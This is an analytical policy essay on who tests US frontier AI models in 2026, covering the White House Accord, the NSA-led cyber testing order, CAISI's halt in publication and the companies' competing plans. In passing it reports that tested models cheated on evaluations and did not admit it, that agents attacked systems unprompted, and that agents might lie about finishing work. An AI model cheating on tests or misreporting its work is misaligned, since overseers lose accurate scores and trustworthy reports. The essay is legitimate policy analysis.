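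Cheating is also a mild form of misalignment, since the agent pursues the score and disregards what the tester wanted. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked. The attack on Hugging Face also began with agents looking for a way to pass impossible tasks. An institute that only wants accurate capability scores therefore still has to study whether models follow the rules of a test. So the American institute has a reason to do some propensity testing even on the narrowest reading of its job, although its interest may stop once it trusts the score.

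### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, and the companies' commitments are voluntary. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

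The accord names alignment directly, which none of the four company submissions of March 2025 did. Each company promises internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and deployment, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The examples that follow are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three the Commerce Department chose in 2025. The separate promise to prevent unintended hacking covers model B because it applies even if nobody asked for the attack.

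The accord is less clear about how much other misalignment it covers. Its opening refers to technology that "behaves as intended", a standard that an agent would fail if it lied about finishing its work. But the specific commitment ties alignment monitoring to "areas like" the three security threats, so a company could reasonably argue that the commitment doesn't cover false progress reports.

The accord also calls for an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee to oversee the work. The auditor checks whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended, which differs somewhat from testing the model. For example, an auditor could confirm that an alarm goes off whenever an agent enters a forbidden system without learning how often the agent would try to enter one. An evaluator could also measure how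 often the agent would try, but the accord doesn't require it.

None of these steps gives the government's testing institute a role. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor or test method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The choice of method could decide the result, since UK AISI's simulations and OpenAI's own tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. Until the companies agree on a standard, each can hire an auditor whose tests resemble its own.

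## Who runs security tests and who sees the results

The September accord gave the government's testing institute no role, but in June President Trump had ordered a separate government scheme for testing frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government networks, makes the scheme's most important decision. This is awkward for the companies that had asked the Commerce Department for national-security testing in 2025, because the agencies responsible for national security have a strong claim to run such tests and are used to keeping their findings secret.

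### The order of June 2026

In May the institute, then called CAISI, signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but its position was weaker than the agreements suggest. In April the White House had asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after just days in the job. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials also told CAISI to take down an announcement about its work with the three companies. This didn't in itself cancel the agreements, but it was an early sign that the White House wanted control over what the institute published.

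Trump had planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May, but he called off the event because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, PBS reports. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to the FDA, the agency that approves medicines before sale. But both the May draft and the final order rule out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press.

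Trump signed the final version on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for this decision while still building a model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The partners are meant to use their early access to better secure critical infrastructure.

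The order doesn't mention CAISI. The three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The scheme is also narrower than anything the companies had proposed, since it covers cyberattacks but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The order left those subjects with CAISI. But like the Commerce Department's 2025 wording, it refers only to "capabilities", so it doesn't require tests of whether a model attacks without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did the following month.

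### The halt in publication

About a week after the signing, Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its findings within the government. The order allows agencies to share their cyber assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so it did not require CAISI to stop publishing.

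The stated reason for CAISI's pause in publishing was temporary, and it became weaker on 1 August, when officials finished the voluntary testing framework on time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the framework as covering only cybersecurity. CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

The framework also stayed secret. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before officials briefed companies on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. At the briefing, officials told a handful of firms that they would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that other firms would not volunteer for a review whose terms they couldn't read. According to Stan (2026),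 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text released.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A company might well volunteer for testing because it fears an order like the one that restricted Anthropic in June. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes that order as the first of its kind.

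ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on criteria it has not specified. The June order doesn't give the administration the power to do that. Officials may be applying pressure in other ways, or ARI may be overstating how often it happens. Outsiders can't easily tell because the framework is unpublished.

In late August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the tests, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

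### The request to hold models back from Britain

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

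A government can reasonably want to be the first to learn what a model built in its country can do. The request also didn't end British testing. UK AISI published results for an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra that same month, and for a later Astra model in December. But once a model is on sale, British testers can no longer report a problem before customers start using it. The American public also loses information, because UK AISI was still publishing results and CAISI was not.

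### An institute without a permanent head

By November, the man who replaced the former Anthropic researcher as director of the American institute, now called CAISSI, had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The institute's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

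Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry, though that fear isn't evidence that they have. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. But the informal arrangement is hard to check because outsiders might not know if the White House asked for a change to a report, particularly now that the institute doesn't publish its reports.

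Security officials were also gaining control of broader AI policy. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, showed that the administration wanted to treat model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Hindustan Times reports that the force's leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, the head of the federal consumer-protection regulator, so its membership only partly supports Toh's reading.

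The task force has since worked mainly on companies' disclosures and internal checks. On 12 November its members discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In early December it met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and planned for the committee overseeing the checks to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

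### OpenAI's case for a civilian tester

On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasted this with the White House's plan, which gave the central role to the NSA.

In March 2025, OpenAI wanted testing to be voluntary, with liability protection for companies that took part. It later wanted Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models were released to the public, and it opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. It still wanted Congress to override state laws, but only those addressing "the same frontier safety risks" as the new federal framework.

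The range of risks had grown too. OpenAI wanted companies to test their models for risks related to:

- cyberattacks
- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- misalignment
- progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI

Misalignment and loss of control were new to the list, but the list covers what companies should test for themselves. CAISI would assess "frontier capabilities", a model's safeguards, and the risks that remain once the model is in use. Those remaining risks seem broad enough for CAISI to check whether an agent attacks without being asked, though OpenAI didn't say so. The plan doesn't call for CAISI to test for bias.

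In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) considers this scope the document's most consequential choice because it leaves out discrimination, privacy, fraud and harm to consumers. She calls the choice defensible because it covers the worst catastrophes, but also convenient because it shifts the burden from developers to the government. The second point is less convincing than the first, since OpenAI also proposed yearly outside audits, compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers, and developers would bear much of that burden.

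Under the plan, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, and the developer would decide whether to make the changes. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if six models arrived in three months and CAISI's staff could finish only four evaluations in time, developers could legally release the other two unevaluated. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up, which is a serious problem for an institute with $10 million a year.

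OpenAI anticipated part of this objection. It wanted Congress to first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and classified computing, and to make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI could do them. Khan mainly worries that Congress could override state laws in a single vote, while tests for loss of control and self-improvement might take years to develop. OpenAI wanted preemption only with the federal framework "in place", but Congress could take that to mean the framework had become law, even if it didn't work yet.

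OpenAI's plan would make some results public again by requiring developers to publish what CAISI found and how they had responded. That is better than publishing nothing, but a company that writes the summary can choose what to emphasise. Khan raises a similar problem with the plan's separate transparency reports, in which companies would decide what to black out. She proposes that companies file the full version confidentially with a regulator. This would work equally well for test findings.

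OpenAI had a commercial interest in who ran the tests. It had worked with CAISI for nearly two years, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies' release plans could suffer if security officials judged a model risky and delayed it. By July OpenAI was complaining that agencies were testing models before the framework was ready. Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked for a process that was "consistent and repeatable", which is a reasonable request whichever agency is in charge.

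### What the other companies wanted

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic (2026) published one that would give the government more power. In an accompanying essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party audits for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the release of an unsafe model "blocked or reversed", Coin Insider reports.

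Under Anthropic's framework, Congress could override state law only for the functions it had taken on, such as testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators. Passing the tests would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits under state law. The framework went further than Anthropic's 2025 submission by requiring tests without first waiting for evidence of critical risks, and by including loss of control among those risks.

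On its policy page, Anthropic also calls for well-funded teams at NIST and notes that it already submits its models to CAISI and UK AISI before release. The American request in September made it harder for Anthropic to keep submitting them to UK AISI.

Google's and Microsoft's views on who should control the tests are harder to establish. Both accepted civilian testing when they signed agreements with CAISI in May, but they signed before Trump's order, so the agreements don't show what either company thinks of the NSA's role. Microsoft's announcement covered "large-scale public safety risks" as well as national security, a wider scope than the order's. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a paper that Lehane welcomed as a contribution to an international framework, a separate issue from which American agency runs the tests.

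In November two members of the House, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would combine compulsory testing with NSA control. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The table compares the bill with the June order and the two companies' plans.

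| Plan (2026) | Who tests | Risks | Compulsory? | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | NSA and other agencies | Cyber | No | The order gives no such power |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and remaining risks | Yes, for the most capable models | No |
| Anthropic, June | Third-party auditors | Cyber, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Yes, above a computing threshold | Yes |
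| American AI Security Act, November | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological | Yes | Generally, unless the review is late |

The two plans that rely on the NSA don't include tests for loss of control, though both companies wanted somebody to run them. Two plans are too few to prove a pattern, but it would make sense for an agency focused on foreign spies and hackers to look for what those people might do with a model. None of the four plans provides for tests of discrimination.

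### What secrecy protects

Officials can keep the tests, the results or the rules secret. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the tests than for the rules.

Publishing the test questions would ruin the test, and others could use a full record of a successful attack to carry out another. Sometimes even revealing the subject of a finding is dangerous. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They did not name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Naming a weak system before its users could replace it might help criminals, so the agencies were probably right to withhold the names. They concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but a bank can't tell from the statement whether its own payments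 are at risk.

Testers can often publish a result without the dangerous details. The GAO's report on planning attacks with chatbots left out the prompts and recipes, FedScoop reports, and didn't link any plan to a particular chatbot. This kept readers from using the report to find the most helpful chatbot for a real attack, but it also meant a school couldn't use it to choose the safest one for its pupils. A testing institute could publish the names once the developer had fixed the problem.

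Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose the NSA's test has 50 tasks and a model must solve 40 to count as a covered frontier model, but errors make six of the tasks impossible. A model that solves 39 of the 44 working tasks, or 89%, would not be covered, although the NSA meant to cover any model that could solve 80%. Errors like this are common enough to plan for. OpenAI gave many of its agents impossible tasks in July, and UK AISI made a mistake in setting up Zero Energy.

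The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, and that no outsider validates either. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. These centres already have secure buildings and skilled technical staff, so they could find the six broken tasks without anyone publishing the test. They don't depend on AI companies for money, so they have no stake in a model's result. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

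Cleared reviewers can't fully replace publication, because other researchers also use the results. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent might book the right flight but do something harmful in the process. Researchers could look for such mistakes if the institute published records of what agents did, with the dangerous parts removed. They could also compare CAISSI's published findings with UK AISI's and investigate any large difference.

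The case for keeping the rules secret is much weaker. An exact score threshold may need protection, since a developer could train a model to score just below it. But it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who may apply for a review, how long it takes or how a company can challenge the result. The same is true of the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish. Without published criteria, a small hospital that misses out on early access to a model can't tell whether it failed to meet a standard or didn't know the right people.

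### Why control moved

The national-security label doesn't seem to have been enough to cause the shift, since a government can treat testing as a security matter and still leave civilians in charge. The Commerce Department gave CAISI a national-security remit in June 2025, and for about a year afterwards the institute remained a civilian tester that could publish its findings. OpenAI's 2026 plan also relied on the government's classified knowledge, but it called for security agencies to lend people and data to CAISI rather than take over.

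The growth in cyber capabilities explains more than the security label does. The Wall Street Journal reported that models able to carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had thrown the administration's hands-off approach into disarray. The June order fits this explanation well, because it moved only cyber testing toward the NSA. If the security label had been the main cause, testing for biological and chemical weapons risks should have moved too.

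However, models' improved hacking ability doesn't explain the secrecy. UK AISI kept publishing, though it tested many of the same models and had "Security" in its name. The comparison is imperfect because the British government has less control over the companies, which are American, but it shows that a government tester can report publicly on dangerous cyber capabilities.

Rivalry between officials probably best explains who gained control of testing and why CAISI stopped publishing. The Wall Street Journal's sources described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. Other officials were upset because they thought a new group would duplicate CAISI's work. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, worried that excessive testing by any agency would slow innovation. The sources were anonymous and may have belonged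 to the losing side, so their account of people's motives deserves some caution. Still, rivalry would explain the removal of the May announcement and the halt in publication better than any new discovery about AI.

The label still made CAISI easier to sideline. Because its remit was almost entirely national security, CAISI could hardly argue that the NSA should stay out of its main field. If it had also been testing models for discrimination, the NSA would have had no claim to that work, though the cyber tests would probably have moved to the NSA anyway.
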